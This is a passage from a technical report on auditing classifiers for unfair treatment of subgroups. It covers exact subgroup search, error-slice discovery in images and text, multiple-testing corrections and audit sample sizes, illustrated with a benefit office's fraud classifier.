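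*Near-Optimal Cryptographic Hardness of Learning With Homogeneous Halfspaces Under Gaussian Marginals* (Huang and Juba, 2026) extends this result to homogeneous half-spaces. It uses the same stripes and puts the half-space's boundary at the centre of the population, at the edge of a positive stripe. Since a normal distribution thins out away from the centre, each positive stripe in the half-space contains slightly more people than the negative stripe just beyond it, so the half-space has slightly more positive decisions than negative ones.

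Huang and Juba rule out any polynomial-time algorithm whose error shrinks as fast as 1/(log d)ᵏ, where d is the number of attributes and k is any constant above 1/2. They also rule out one that always finds some fixed fraction of the worst score. These results are compatible with the 2024 algorithm, which guarantees a fixed error however many attributes there are, because in the hard cases the unfairness itself shrinks as attributes are added, until it is smaller than that error. All these results describe what happens as the number of attributes grows, so an auditor with 20 attributes can't use them to work out how large a disparity a particular program might miss.

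### Maximum Subgroup Discrepancy

An auditor can also accept that a search may sometimes be slow and insist on an exact answer. Němeček, Kozdoba and colleagues (2025), in *Bias Detection via Maximum Subgroup Discrepancy*, do this for groups described by conjunctions. Their measure compares two populations and finds the group whose share of one differs most from its share of the other. For an audit, the two populations can be the people the classifier flags and those it doesn't:

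maximum subgroup discrepancy = max over groups S of |Pr(S | flagged) − Pr(S | not flagged)|.

The young single parents make up 180 (18%) of the 1,000 honest claimants whom the classifier flags and 420 (4.7%) of the 9,000 honest claimants it doesn't flag. Their discrepancy is 13.3 percentage points.

This turns out to be the score of Kearns and colleagues on a different scale. Němeček, Kozdoba and colleagues (2026), in *Intersectional Fairness via Mixed-Integer Optimization*, prove that for every group

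discrepancy = share × disparity / (Pr(flagged) × Pr(not flagged)).

Here that is 0.012 / (0.1 × 0.9) = 0.133. The denominator is the same for every group, so the same group is always worst on both measures. The 100 carers therefore also rank below the young single parents on the new measure. A tolerance has to be converted, though, and in this office 0.01 on the old scale is 11.1 points of discrepancy.

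Most ways to measure the distance between two populations need a number of records that grows exponentially with the number of attributes. For this measure the number grows only in proportion. With p yes/no attributes there are at most 3ᵖ groups, and the uncertainty depends on the logarithm of that number. If the auditor has at least N records from each population, then with probability at least 1 − 2δ the true value exceeds the measured one by no more than

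4 √((2p + log(2/δ)) / (2N)).

This guarantee is cautious, and the measure was much steadier in practice than it implies. A margin of 5 points at 95% confidence requires about 78,000 records from each population for 10 attributes, and about 142,000 for 20. With only 1,000 flagged claimants, the benefit office would have a margin of 44 points, which is too wide to be useful.

### Exact search and how long it takes

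To find the group, Němeček and colleagues use mixed-integer optimisation, in which some unknowns must be whole numbers and others can take any value. A yes/no unknown for each condition records whether the rule includes it, and an unknown for each person records whether that person belongs to the group. Constraints ensure that the group contains everyone who meets all the rule's conditions, and no one else. Another constraint sets a minimum group size, which was ten people in the experiments. A commercial solver then looks for the rule with the largest discrepancy. It can discard many rules at once when it proves that none could beat the best one so far.

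Němeček and colleagues tested the search on ten comparisons in American census data, such as Californians who earned more than $50,000 against those who earned less, or residents of Hawaii against residents of Maine. The datasets had between about 10,000 and 380,000 records, and the largest set of candidates had more than five billion groups. With a ten-minute limit, the solver found the best group and proved it was the best in 237 of 250 runs. The other 13 runs were on three datasets with many records and many protected attributes.

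They also repeated the measurement on samples of 1,000 records or more. Their estimates settled quickly, while two standard distances, total variation and Wasserstein distance, kept changing as the samples grew. A third, maximum mean discrepancy, was about as stable as their measure but doesn't identify a group. Two rule-learning programs that don't guarantee finding the best rule gave more erratic results.

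Hsu and colleagues argue that a solver's failure to find a group does not prove that a classifier is fair. Solvers round numbers and take complicated shortcuts to save time, and either can make them wrongly report that no solution exists. This matters most when an operator wants to certify a classifier. Auditors can still use counting to check any group the solver does find, so an exact search is at least as trustworthy as a heuristic one for detecting problems.

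In their 2026 paper, Němeček and colleagues compared their search with GerryFair, the heuristic program of Kearns and colleagues, on samples of 50,000 people from five census datasets. Both searched half-spaces for the group with the highest score. Němeček's solver consistently found groups with notably higher scores than GerryFair did, although it ran out of time before proving that no group scored higher. GerryFair could therefore report that a classifier is within the tolerance when it isn't, as regression did with the young single parents.

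Němeček and colleagues also used the exact search in training. The solver finds a classifier, searches for a group whose score exceeds the tolerance, adds a fairness constraint for that group and repeats the process. This avoids writing a constraint for every group, which would be impractical because one of the datasets has 56 million of them. For that dataset, about ten constraints were enough on average when groups were conjunctions, and no run on any dataset needed more than 47. The classifiers were only modestly less accurate than ones trained without constraints. On new records, the worst score usually exceeded the tolerance, but by less than 50%. The method needs models simple enough for a solver to handle, such as linear formulas and small decision trees, and each run had a four-hour limit.

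### The same search for predicted probabilities

If the classifier predicts probabilities, an auditor can use the same search to find groups for which the predictions are too high or too low on average, by replacing "decision minus overall rate" with "outcome minus predicted probability". A predictor is multiaccurate if the average of this difference, weighted by the group's share, is close to zero in every candidate group. Multicalibration, introduced earlier, also requires the average difference to be close to zero among group members who received the same prediction.

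Suppose a system assigns a 20% risk of fraud to 100 members of a group and a 40% risk to the other 100, and 10 of the first hundred and 50 of the second turn out to be fraudulent. The system predicted 60 cases in total and there were 60, so it passes a test of multiaccuracy for this group. It fails multicalibration because it overestimated the risk for the first hundred and underestimated it for the second.

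An auditor can also use the search to correct the predictions. When the program finds a group whose share times average error exceeds a tolerance α, it shifts the predictions for that group by the average error and searches again. Correcting one group can make the predictions worse for another that overlaps with it, but the program makes at most 1/α² corrections, because each one reduces the mean squared error by at least α² and that error starts at no more than 1. For multicalibration, the program does the same for the members of a group who share a prediction.

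These corrections reach only the groups the searcher can find. According to Hsu and colleagues, the published experiments on multiaccuracy also relied on linear regression. A system might overestimate the risk of black men and white women and underestimate everyone else's by the same amount. The errors would then cancel within each race and each sex, so a linear regression on race and sex would detect no error to correct.

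## Finding groups in images and text by analysing where errors cluster

Every search described so far needs a table with a named column for each attribute, which photographs and free text don't have. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels is a list of 150,528 numbers, and a rule such as "pixel 4,017 is dark" doesn't describe anything people would recognise. An auditor could give a text one column per word, but two complaints about late delivery may share hardly any words.

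Suppose, for this section only, that the benefit office's classifier also reads a photograph of each claimant's tenancy agreement. It wrongly flags 55% of the 1,000 honest claimants who sent a blurred photograph and 5% of the 9,000 who sent a sharp one, again a total of 1,000 wrong flags. The office's data has no column for blur, so a rule search can't find the problem.

A neural network can turn each photograph into an embedding, a shorter list of numbers in which similar inputs get similar values. The simplest source is the classifier's last hidden layer, which holds the numbers it computes just before its answer. ResNet-18, a common image network, computes 512 of these numbers for each photograph. If we treat them as coordinates, each photograph becomes a point, and blurred photographs may lie close together.

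An auditor can then look for regions with many errors. *Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness* (2025) defines an error slice as a subset whose average loss exceeds the overall average by a set margin, and whose members are as coherent as possible, so that people can see what the members have in common. The auditor has to search data that the developers kept out of training, because deep networks usually fit their training data almost perfectly and so make few errors on it.

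### Searching for one region with many errors

The Spotlight method of d'Eon and colleagues does this with the soft weights described earlier, which fall with distance from a centre. It sets a minimum total weight, because otherwise the spotlight would shrink until it contained only the worst example.

The search starts with a spotlight wide enough to cover the whole dataset. At each of 5,000 steps, the program makes the small change to the centre and width that would raise the weighted loss fastest. A penalty keeps the total weight from falling below the minimum. To find a second spotlight, the program reduces each example's loss in proportion to its weight in the first one and starts again. Each search took less than a minute.

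Someone has to choose the minimum spotlight size. When d'Eon and colleagues tried several, spotlights covering about 0.1% of the data were hard to describe, and those covering about 10% included too many examples with low losses. They therefore chose sizes in between, with a smaller one for images (2%) because a person can scan images by eye.

One test used a network trained to predict the perceived gender of faces in FairFace, a dataset with roughly equal numbers of people from seven racial groups. Five spotlights picked out faces in profile, young children, shadowed or partly hidden faces, black faces in poor light, and Asian faces. The program had no access to the race and age labels.

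They also examined a program that classifies Amazon reviews as positive or negative. The first spotlight contained reviews in Spanish, which the program consistently classified as negative because its developers had trained it only on English. The others contained long reviews of novels and reviews that mentioned customer service. By contrast, the individual reviews with the highest losses were nearly all mislabelled, such as a scathing review with a rating of four or five stars. An auditor who read only those reviews would have found mistakes in the data but learned little about the classifier.

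The results for chest X-rays were less clear. Two spotlights contained images with a letter "R" at the side and images with very high contrast, but both patterns were also easy to see among the individual errors. The team had no training in radiology and couldn't tell whether the images in other spotlights had anything medically important in common.

For a more objective test, they took 3,000 images from 60 narrow categories, such as Chihuahuas, and scrambled the labels of one category. They did this 600 times. The Spotlight's F1 score, which combines the share of the scrambled category it found with the share of its selection that belonged to that category, was typically around 0.7. Ordinary clustering sometimes did as well but often did much worse.

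The classifier's own embedding may leave out the differences needed to find a group. If a classifier tells land birds from water birds by the background, its last layer will mostly describe backgrounds, and the Spotlight won't be able to separate the birds. *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) similarly argues that, because developers train networks to ignore irrelevant variation, an embedding may no longer contain the flaw that causes the errors. For example, a network trained to read tenancy agreements might give a blurred and a sharp photograph of the same page nearly the same embedding.

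### Clustering images, labels and predictions together

Domino, the method of Eyuboglu and colleagues, takes its embedding from a separate network instead. For everyday photographs, that network is CLIP, which was trained on captioned images to give a picture and a matching description similar embeddings.

Domino then fits a mixture model, which divides all the data into slices at once. Each slice has a size, a typical embedding with some spread around it, a typical mix of true labels and a typical mix of predictions. An image's probability of belonging to a slice is proportional to

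P(slice) × P(embedding | slice) × [P(label | slice) × P(prediction | slice)]^γ.

This is the formula for statistical clusters from earlier in the report, with an added factor for labels and predictions. The exponent γ sets how much that factor counts compared with what the image looks like. Suppose two slices are the same size, 90% of the claimants in each are honest, and the classifier flags 80% of the blurred slice and 8% of the sharp one. For an honest claimant who is flagged, the added factor is ten times as large for the blurred slice. If the photograph is 100 times as typical of the sharp slice, the claimant's probability of belonging to the blurred slice is 9% with γ = 1 and almost 100% with γ = 10. A high γ therefore produces slices with more errors, but their members may not look alike.

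To describe a slice, Domino averages its members' embeddings, subtracts the average for their class, and returns the phrase whose embedding best matches the difference. In an example from Stanford AI Lab's *Discovering systematic errors with cross-modal embeddings*, Domino examined how well a standard network recognised cars and found two problem slices, photographs taken inside cars and photographs of racing cars. A sports broadcaster would care about the errors on racing cars, while a self-driving car company might not care about either slice.

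Eyuboglu and colleagues built a benchmark of 1,235 tests with planted slices, using photographs, chest X-rays and recordings of brain activity. They gave the classifiers three kinds of weakness:

- Some slices were rare in the training data.
- In others, the classifier could rely on a misleading clue. For example, a classifier that detects collapsed lungs by the drains doctors use to treat them will miss untreated patients.
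- The remaining slices had many wrong labels.

Domino recovered 36% of the planted slices, while earlier methods recovered at most 23%. For everyday photographs, the phrase it ranked first among thousands was the slice's name or a synonym in roughly 35% to 41% of tests, depending on the kind of weakness.

With trained classifiers and everyday photographs, replacing CLIP embeddings with those from the classifier's own last layer lowered precision-at-10, the share of a slice's ten top-ranked members that actually belong to it, by nearly 15 points. But for misleading clues in photographs, sorting the images into the four cells of the confusion matrix beat Domino. d'Eon and colleagues write that the Spotlight's scores in this benchmark don't match their own experience, and they suspect that unsuitable settings lowered them.

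These scores also overstate how well every method would work in a real audit. The benchmark scores each planted slice using the discovered slice that matches it best, but an auditor who doesn't already know the true slices can't pick out the best match. Even so, Domino missed almost two thirds of the planted slices, so an auditor who finds no underperforming slices can't conclude that the classifier has none.

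### Where a slice's description comes from

Domino's phrase describes the images as CLIP represents them, which may have nothing to do with why the classifier got them wrong. *CB-SLICE* (Konforti, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by working with concept bottleneck models. These models first predict concepts that people understand, such as "asymmetry" or "dark skin", and then use only those predictions to classify a mole as cancerous or not. An auditor can overwrite a predicted concept and see how the classification changes.

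CB-SLICE starts with the misclassified images and scores each concept by how much it could change the model's answer:

score = (1 − c) × D(answer if absent, answer) + c × D(answer if present, answer).

Here c is the model's probability that the concept is present, and D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one set of probabilities is from another. A concept that makes no difference to the model's answer scores zero. Suppose a model gives asymmetry and cancer each a probability of 0.3. Setting asymmetry to "absent" lowers the probability of cancer to 0.1, and setting it to "present" raises it to 0.8. The score is then 0.7 × 0.12 + 0.3 × 0.53 = 0.24.

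The program keeps the highest-scoring concepts for each class and clusters the errors by the model's predictions of those concepts. To describe a slice, it overwrites concepts again and selects the ones that change an image's probability of belonging to that slice. It can also rank slices, starting with those whose images look alike and receive the same wrong answer. On several benchmarks, CB-SLICE recovered known biases better than earlier methods.

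The explanations are more trustworthy than captions from another network, but few classifiers in use have this structure, and the method can't identify a concept that nobody included. CB-SLICE also clusters only the errors, so every member of a slice is misclassified. To learn whether "dark skin" marks a group with a high error rate, an auditor also has to count the images of dark skin that the model classified correctly.

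Hospital X-rays come with written reports and technical records, which provide another source of descriptions. In *A Multimodal Slice Discovery Framework for Systematic Failure Detection and Explanation*, Liu, Bhatia and Fetit (2026) extended Domino to use the images, reports and records. They trained chest X-ray classifiers with a planted weakness, ran each test 100 times on 300 images, and measured precision-at-10. The baseline is the share of all misclassified images that had the planted attribute.

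| Material used | Misleading clue (medical devices) | Rare view (from the side) | Wrong labels (frontal view) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image | 0.57 | 0.62 | 0.67 |
| Image and technical record | 0.64 | 0.76 | 0.69 |
| Technical record | 0.54 | 0.91 | 0.36 |
| Report and technical record | 0.55 | 0.85 | 0.74 |
| Baseline without slices | 0.47 | 0.30 | 0.67 |

The most impressive score, 0.91, is for a weakness that appears explicitly in the technical record, so a rule search of those records should have found it too. With wrong labels, the image-only version did no better than the baseline, and the version using only the technical record produced no valid slice in more than half of the runs.

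The program describes a slice by finding words that are more common in its records than in those of correctly classified images. For the wrong labels, the most distinctive word was "portable". Portable machines take frontal X-rays, so the word pointed to the planted weakness, but an auditor without medical knowledge would probably have missed the connection.

### Starting from a description

An auditor can also write the descriptions first and then test them. *GH-ESD* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to list conditions likely to cause errors in programs that locate objects. Examples include "bicycle lying on the ground" and "bicycle at night". The model adds others based on captions of a sample of the images. A second model, which processes both pictures and text, then answers yes or no to whether each object fits a description. The strength of its "yes" relative to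 its "no" gives a membership score between 0 and 1.

If a description identifies a real weakness, errors should become more common as the score rises. The program sorts the objects that score above 0.5, moves a window along the list and fits a line to the errors in each window. It accepts the description if the steepest slope exceeds 0.2.

Small windows can easily pass this threshold by chance. Suppose a window contains five bicycles with scores from 0.90 to 0.94, and the program misses only the one that scored 0.94. The slope is then 20, a hundred times the threshold. Auditors should prefer the stricter test that Zhang and colleagues also describe, which requires a rank correlation of at least 0.5 and a p-value below 0.05.

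To evaluate the method, the team built a dataset of over 12,000 images in which experts had defined 42 kinds of failure. Human annotators spent 1,500 hours matching objects to these kinds. For locating objects, GH-ESD reached a precision-at-10 of 0.73, compared with 0.63 for the best alternative. The test is easier than a real audit because the team replaced all predictions outside the defined slices with correct answers, so no unrelated errors could interfere with the search.

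Sometimes a person has noticed a few similar errors and wants to find the rest. Zhang, Wald and colleagues (2025), in *Active Slice Discovery in Large Language Models*, tested a way to do this on online comments that people had labelled as toxic or not. Their program learns to recognise members of a slice from the internal representations of the language model Llama 3.1. A person judges whether the comments it classifies with the least confidence belong to the slice, and the program uses each answer to improve its next guess.

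After 250 answers, about 2% of the 12,504 available, the best version was right 85.8% of the time about whether readers had reacted to a comment with "disagree". Comments about women or Christians were easier to recognise than those that had provoked a particular reaction, probably because they share more words. The experiments measured how well the program recognised members of slices that people had already defined. They didn't show that it could discover a new slice, or that a toxicity classifier made more errors on these comments.

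### Whether people draw the right conclusions

Most of these methods leave the last step to a person, who looks at a slice and decides what its members have in common. Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023), in *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, tested whether people get this right. They showed each of 15 computer science students 12 sets of up to 20 photographs. All the photographs in a set contained the same kind of object, such as a giraffe or broccoli. Some sets came from Domino and some from a similar program called PlaneSpot. The rest were random samples of photographs in which the model had missed the object.

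For each set, the students described a group they thought the model did badly on. The researchers then collected other photographs that fitted the description. They counted the description as correct if the model's accuracy on these photographs was at least 20 percentage points below its accuracy for that object in general. They found enough photographs to check 136 of the 180 descriptions.

| Source of the photographs | Correct descriptions |
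|---|---|
| Random errors | 35% |
| PlaneSpot | 49% |
| Domino | 73% |

Only the difference between Domino and the random errors was statistically significant. Domino evidently helped, but more than a quarter of the conclusions people drew from it were wrong.

Descriptions that fitted at least 15 of the 20 photographs were correct 60% of the time, about as often as all descriptions based on the two programs (61%). This is a serious problem for the many studies that judge a method by whether its slices look coherent.

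This is because the programs select for errors. Suppose a model misses broccoli in 30% of all photographs that contain it, including 60 of 200 photographs of broccoli on pizza. If a program gathers 20 of those 60, a person will see a coherent group full of errors and conclude that the model does badly on broccoli on pizza, although it does no worse there than elsewhere.

People also described the same set differently. Three students looked at each set from the two programs, and all three gave equivalent descriptions for only 25% of the sets. For 30%, they gave three different descriptions. So an auditor should ask several people to describe each set and check each description on new data.

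No one seems to have replicated the experiment, and later studies have mostly addressed different questions. *HiBug2*'s (2025) user study asked people which of two methods they preferred for qualities such as coherence and insight, but preferences can't show whether their conclusions were true. More usefully, *VISLIX* (2025) lets experts edit a slice or define one in words, then calculates how the model performs on it, so they can test an idea before acting on it.

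### From an error slice to a group of people

An error slice can be a group of inputs, such as blurred photographs, rather than a group of people. To find out whether the slice affects some people more than others, an auditor has to link each input to the personal characteristics of the person it came from. In the benefit office, suppose 300 of the 600 young single parents sent blurred photographs, as did 700 of the 9,400 other honest claimants.

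| Honest claimants | Blurred | Wrongly flagged | Sharp | Wrongly flagged | Overall rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Young single parents | 300 | 165 (55%) | 300 | 15 (5%) | 30% |
| Everyone else | 700 | 385 (55%) | 8,700 | 435 (5%) | 8.7% |

Blur now accounts for the whole disparity. The classifier treats young single parents like anyone else with the same quality of photograph, but half of their photographs are blurred, compared with 7% of other people's. A slice search would return "blurred photographs" without showing that young single parents are affected most, and a rule search would return "under 30 and single parent" without showing the cause. If instead 10% of each group's photographs were blurred, errors would still cluster in the blurred photographs, but both groups would have a false positive rate of 10%, so young single parents wouldn't be at a disadvantage.

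In *Subgroup Performance Analysis in Hidden Stratifications*, Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues (2025) analysed chest X-rays with a version of Domino that doesn't need the true labels to form slices. The slices differed more in accuracy than groups defined by recorded attributes did, but they didn't correspond well to patients' sex, age or ethnicity.

A larger analysis, *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI* (Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues, 2026), studied a classifier that detects enlarged hearts, using a collection of 223,228 X-rays. Accuracy ranged from 61% to 92% across 15 discovered slices, compared with 80% to 94% across groups defined by recorded attributes. The slices were most strongly associated with how the hospital took the image, such as the direction of the X-ray, and with objects such as tubes. Seven of the 15 slice descriptions included the word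 "unknown" because the records couldn't fully explain what the images had in common.

The worst slice is less informative than it looks because it largely reproduces the set of positive predictions, much like the trivial group of everyone a classifier flags. This happened because the method uses predictions to form slices. The classifier called nearly every image in the slice positive and was right about 61% of them. Judging by the figures for the whole dataset, it was right about roughly 58% of all the images it called positive. In a similar case from the 2025 study, one slice of skin lesion images had an accuracy of 5% because the classifier had called almost all of its 721 harmless lesions malignant.

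The search also missed a disparity that was easy to find in the records. For black patients, the classifier wrongly reported an enlarged heart in 11% of healthy cases, compared with 6% for all patients, yet none of the 15 slices was significantly associated with being black. Slice discovery therefore can't replace checking the listed groups, but it can provide leads. One slice was associated with needing an interpreter, and in that slice the classifier detected only 37% of enlarged hearts, compared with 47% overall. A hospital could follow up by comparing patients who need an interpreter with others whose X-rays show similar devices.

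Another approach is to combine personal characteristics with image conditions from the start. Aslam, Alsayed and colleagues (2026) did this in *CIFA* for networks that classify faces by gender. For two of their three datasets, they measured each image's brightness and sharpness and divided each measure into low, medium and high. This gave them named columns, which they could combine with race and age as in a rule search. The third dataset already had labels for features such as glasses and blur.

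On the UTKFace dataset, a ResNet-50 network was 92.3% accurate overall and 86.6% accurate on the brightest images, the image condition where it did worst. Its accuracy was only 65.9% in the worst combination of personal characteristics and image conditions. That figure matches 29 correct answers out of 44, and with so few images the margin of error would be about 14 points either way. The lowest accuracy among many combinations will also be low partly by chance.

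Aslam and colleagues then retrained the network in several ways and repeated the audit with the same groups. One method, Group DRO, concentrates on the groups with the highest loss. Another, group-weighted training, gives more weight to examples from small groups.

| Training method | Overall accuracy | Worst group | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 92.3% | 65.9% | 26.4 points |
| Group DRO | 89.4% | 72.7% | 16.7 points |
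| Group-weighted | 92.7% | 74.2% | 18.5 points |

Group DRO produced the smallest gap, but only because it made the network less accurate overall. Group-weighted training was more accurate both for the worst group and on average, so an auditor who compared only the gaps would have recommended the wrong method. Group-weighted training didn't have this advantage on every dataset and network. With a different network on FairFace, it left the worst group's accuracy unchanged at 71.4%, while training on artificially blurred and darkened images raised that accuracy to 77.4%.

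## How much evidence is needed before a found group counts as real

An auditor who looks at enough groups will find some that seem badly treated, even if the classifier treats everyone alike. Suppose each honest claimant has an independent 10% chance of being wrongly flagged, and an auditor divides 10,000 of them into 200 groups of 50. The groups will average five wrong flags each, but any one group has a 2.45% chance of ten or more, so about five of the 200 will have a false positive rate of 20% or higher. The worst group will typically have 11 or 12 wrong flags, a rate of 22% or 24%.

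If the auditor tested any of these five groups alone, the result would be significant at the 5% level. The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% by the number of groups tested. Each group then needs a p-value below 0.00025, which for a group of 50 means at least 15 wrong flags, or 30%. This keeps the chance of even one false alarm below 5%, but it misses real disparities. A group of 50 with a true rate of 30% would reach 15 flags only 55% of the time. Scan statistics address the same problem by repeating the whole search on simulated data.

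### Why the worst group looks worse than it is

A search picks the group with the highest observed rate, which is likely to reflect chance as well as worse treatment. For example, suppose ten groups of 50 all have a true false positive rate of 20%, compared with 10% for everyone. The highest observed rate will be 29% on average, so the auditor would report a gap of 19 points, almost twice the true gap of 10.

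A strict significance test makes the exaggeration worse. If a group of 50 needs 15 wrong flags to pass, a group of that size with a true rate of 20% can pass only when its observed rate is 30% or more. Every such group the auditor reports will therefore seem to have at least twice its true disparity.

Auditors usually correct for this by searching for a group in one part of the audit sample and measuring its disparity in the other. The second part wasn't used to choose the group, so the estimate from it is right on average. This is probably why the biases that Zhang and Neill's scan found were smaller on held-out data.

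Holding back data need not make a real group harder to confirm. Suppose the sample contains 1,000 honest claimants, 60 of them young single parents, and the auditor splits it in half. If the search of the first half returns only this group, the second half needs just one test. If the auditor treats the average rate of 10% as known, seven wrong flags among the 30 young single parents in that half would be significant, and a group with a true rate of 30% has an 84% chance of reaching seven. Without a split, a Bonferroni correction for all 239 rules in the benefit office's table would require 16 wrong flags among the 60, and the same group would have about a 76% chance of reaching 16.

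The split helps only if the search finds the right group in the first half, which, like the second, contains just 30 of the group's members. The auditor can also use the second half only once. If the first group fails the test and the auditor searches for another, the second half has become part of the search.

### Bounds that hold for every group at once

Cherian and Candès show how an auditor can use all the data for both searching and testing. They calculate a bound on each candidate group's disparity so that, with 95% probability, all the bounds are correct at once. The auditor can then pick the worst group after seeing the results and still trust its bound.

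The method uses the bootstrap, which estimates random error by resampling the data:

1. Draw a new sample of the same size from the audit sample, with replacement, so that some people appear several times and others not at all.
2. For every candidate group, calculate how much larger the disparity is in the new sample than in the original one, and scale the result to make groups of different sizes comparable.
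3. Keep only the largest of these scaled differences.
4. Repeat this several hundred times and find the value t* that 95% of the largest differences don't exceed.

The lower bound for a group G is then

observed disparity − t* × s(G) / share(G)²,

where s(G) is the scaling factor from the second step. Without scaling (s = 1), the margin for a group with a 6% share would be 69 times as wide as for a group with a 50% share. Cherian and Candès therefore set s(G) to roughly share(G)^(3/2) times the standard deviation of the results within the group. The margin then depends on the square root of the group's size, as in an ordinary confidence interval, and is only about three times as wide for the smaller group. They stop adjusting s(G) in this way below a minimum share, such as 1%, because nobody can reliably estimate the variation in tiny groups.

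The bootstrap also accounts for overlap between groups. The rates for women and for young women tend to rise and fall together, so testing both adds less risk of a false alarm than testing two unrelated groups. The Bonferroni correction does not adjust for this, so it requires more evidence than necessary.

The proof covers infinitely many groups, such as all possible age ranges, provided their VC dimension is finite. But each repetition requires a new search for the largest difference, so in practice auditors usually have to use a long finite list of groups. With 1,600 records and 1,275 ranges of a single variable, an audit took less than seven seconds. For soft groups whose weights vary smoothly with people's features, the search reduces to a standard matrix calculation. An audit of infinitely many such groups took about 1.5 seconds.

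The guarantee applies to large samples. In simulations with bounds meant to hold 90% of the time, all the bounds held in 82% to 84% of trials with 100 records and in 88% to 91% of trials with 1,600.

An auditor can use upper bounds in the same way to certify that no group's disparity exceeds a limit. This takes a lot of data. In one simulation, Cherian and Candès tried to certify the ranges in which a model's error was acceptably low. They certified only 15% of those ranges with 100 records, and 71% with 1,600.

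### Limiting the share of false flags

Cherian and Candès accept a weaker guarantee when searching for harmed groups, because wrongly flagging a group does less damage than wrongly certifying one. They limit the false discovery rate, the expected share of flagged groups that don't have the disparity.

The auditor first calculates a p-value for each group, using the bootstrap to estimate the random error in its disparity. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure then sorts the p-values from lowest to highest and compares each with a limit that rises along the list. With 200 groups and a false discovery rate of 10%, the limit is 0.0005 for the lowest p-value and rises by 0.0005 for each one after it. The auditor finds the last p-value that is within its limit and flags that group and all those before it. Suppose the lowest p-values are 0.0001, 0.0008, 0.0014 and 0.0040. The third is within its limit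 of 0.0015, but the fourth is above its limit of 0.0020. If all later p-values are also above their limits, the auditor flags three groups. A Bonferroni correction would flag only the first.

The worst of the 200 fairly treated groups, with 11 or 12 wrong flags, would have a p-value of 0.009 or 0.003, so the procedure would not report it. But the guarantee applies to the list of reported groups as a whole. If an auditor picks the most striking of ten reported groups for a press release, the chance that this group is a false alarm may be higher or lower than 10%.

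Cherian and Candès prove that the procedure works in large samples if the groups don't overlap or if each person's result is a yes or no, such as whether the classifier wrongly flagged them. The proof also assumes that the comparison rate is known. To test the procedure when these assumptions fail, they trained models to predict income from Californian census data and tested 89 groups defined by age, race and sex. In 1,000 trials at each sample size, the false discovery rate never exceeded 4.5%, although the limit was 10%. The trials didn't measure how many real disparities the audit missed.

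An audit of the COMPAS data tested roughly 50 combinations of race, sex and age for false positive rates more than 5 percentage points above average. It flagged nearly every group of defendants under 25. Among black defendants, the disparity was concentrated in the younger ones. A second test looked for groups whose high-risk labels were correct at least 5 points less often than average, and it flagged only three: women, women under 25, and white women under 25. Black defendants labelled high-risk were at least 1.87 points more likely to reoffend than white defendants with the same label, at 90% confidence. An auditor who checked only race or only age would not have found the result for women.

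### Locating a group of unknown size

Sometimes the auditor believes that a model has become worse for some group but doesn't know how large the group is. In *The Lifecycle of a Statistical Model*, Ali, Cauchois and Duchi (2021) rank each recent error among errors from an earlier period and convert the rank to a standard normal score. An error larger than 95% of the earlier ones gets a score of about 1.64. If nothing has changed, the scores average zero in every group.

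For each candidate group, they add up the scores and divide by the square root of the number of members. They then subtract a penalty proportional to

√(d × log(en / members)),

where n is the number of people, d is the VC dimension of the candidate groups and e is about 2.72. The penalty is needed because a population contains many more distinct small groups than large ones, so the highest score among the small ones is more likely to be a fluke. The penalty for a group with 1% of the people is about 1.8 times the penalty for a group with half of them. Without it, lucky small groups could crowd out a large group with a real but moderate problem.

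Ali and colleagues also prove that, in the hardest cases, no search method can reliably locate a group of k people unless the average rise in their scores is at least of the order of √(d × log(n/k) / k) standard deviations. Among 10,000 people, a group of 60 therefore needs a rise more than four times as large as a group of 600 does.

One test of the method used forecasts of COVID-19 in 3,140 American counties in 2021, with circles of neighbouring counties as the candidate groups. In mid-April, when cases rose suddenly in Michigan, the method picked out a region that covered the whole state. A list of the counties with the largest individual errors included only some of Michigan's counties, along with others scattered across the country. This is a useful check that the regions make sense, but nobody knew the true regions. Retraining the model using the regions the method found barely improved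 the forecasts. The typical error, relative to that of a simple forecast that repeated the previous figure, fell from 0.791 to 0.786.

When groups overlap, Ali and colleagues use a stricter version of the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure that allows for any dependence between the p-values. With 200 groups, this version divides every p-value limit by about 5.9. An auditor checking for wrong flags doesn't need the stricter version, because Cherian and Candès's proof covers overlapping groups when results are yes/no.

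### How many people an audit needs

Before collecting data, an auditor should calculate how large a sample would give a good chance of detecting a disparity. This chance is the test's power, and researchers usually aim for 80%. Singh, Xia and colleagues (2023), in *A Brief Tutorial on Sample Size Calculations for Fairness Audits*, give a formula for comparing two groups:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (σ₁²/p₁ + σ₂²/(1 − p₁)) / (gap − tolerance)².

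n is the total sample size, p₁ is the fraction of the sample in the first group, and 1.96 and 0.84 are the values for 5% significance and 80% power. If everyone in the sample is honest, a group with false positive rate r has σ² = r(1 − r).

For the benefit office, suppose a gap of up to 5 points is tolerable. Young single parents have a rate of 30% and everyone else 8.7%, so σ₁² is 0.21 and σ₂² is 0.08. The number of honest claimants the auditor needs depends heavily on how the auditor draws the sample:

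| Sampling method | Young single parents | Others | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 64 | 998 | 1,062 |
| Half from each group | 86 | 86 | 172 |
| In proportion to σ | 100 | 62 | 162 |

The last method needs the fewest people because it samples more heavily from the group whose results vary more. But an auditor can oversample young single parents only after deciding to look at them. If the auditor has to search all 239 rules in a random sample and applies a Bonferroni correction, the critical value rises from 1.96 to about 3.7, and the audit needs roughly 2,800 honest claimants.

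The sample must also contain enough people with the relevant outcome. If a fifth of claims are fraudulent, an auditor measuring false positive rates needs about 1,250 claims to get 1,000 honest ones. False negative rates are harder to measure because they depend on the fraudulent claims, which are fewer. For a model that predicts income, Singh and colleagues found that comparing true positive rates took about 1.6 times as many people as comparing rates of positive decisions.

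### What a clean result means in a small group

If the sample size is fixed, the auditor can use the same calculation to find the minimum detectable effect, the smallest true gap that the test has an 80% chance of detecting. The table gives exact calculations for one group, chosen beforehand, compared with a known average rate of 10%.

| Honest people in the group | Minimum detectable gap |
|---|---|
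| 600 | 4 points |
| 200 | 7 points |
| 50 | 14 points |
| 20 | 27 points |

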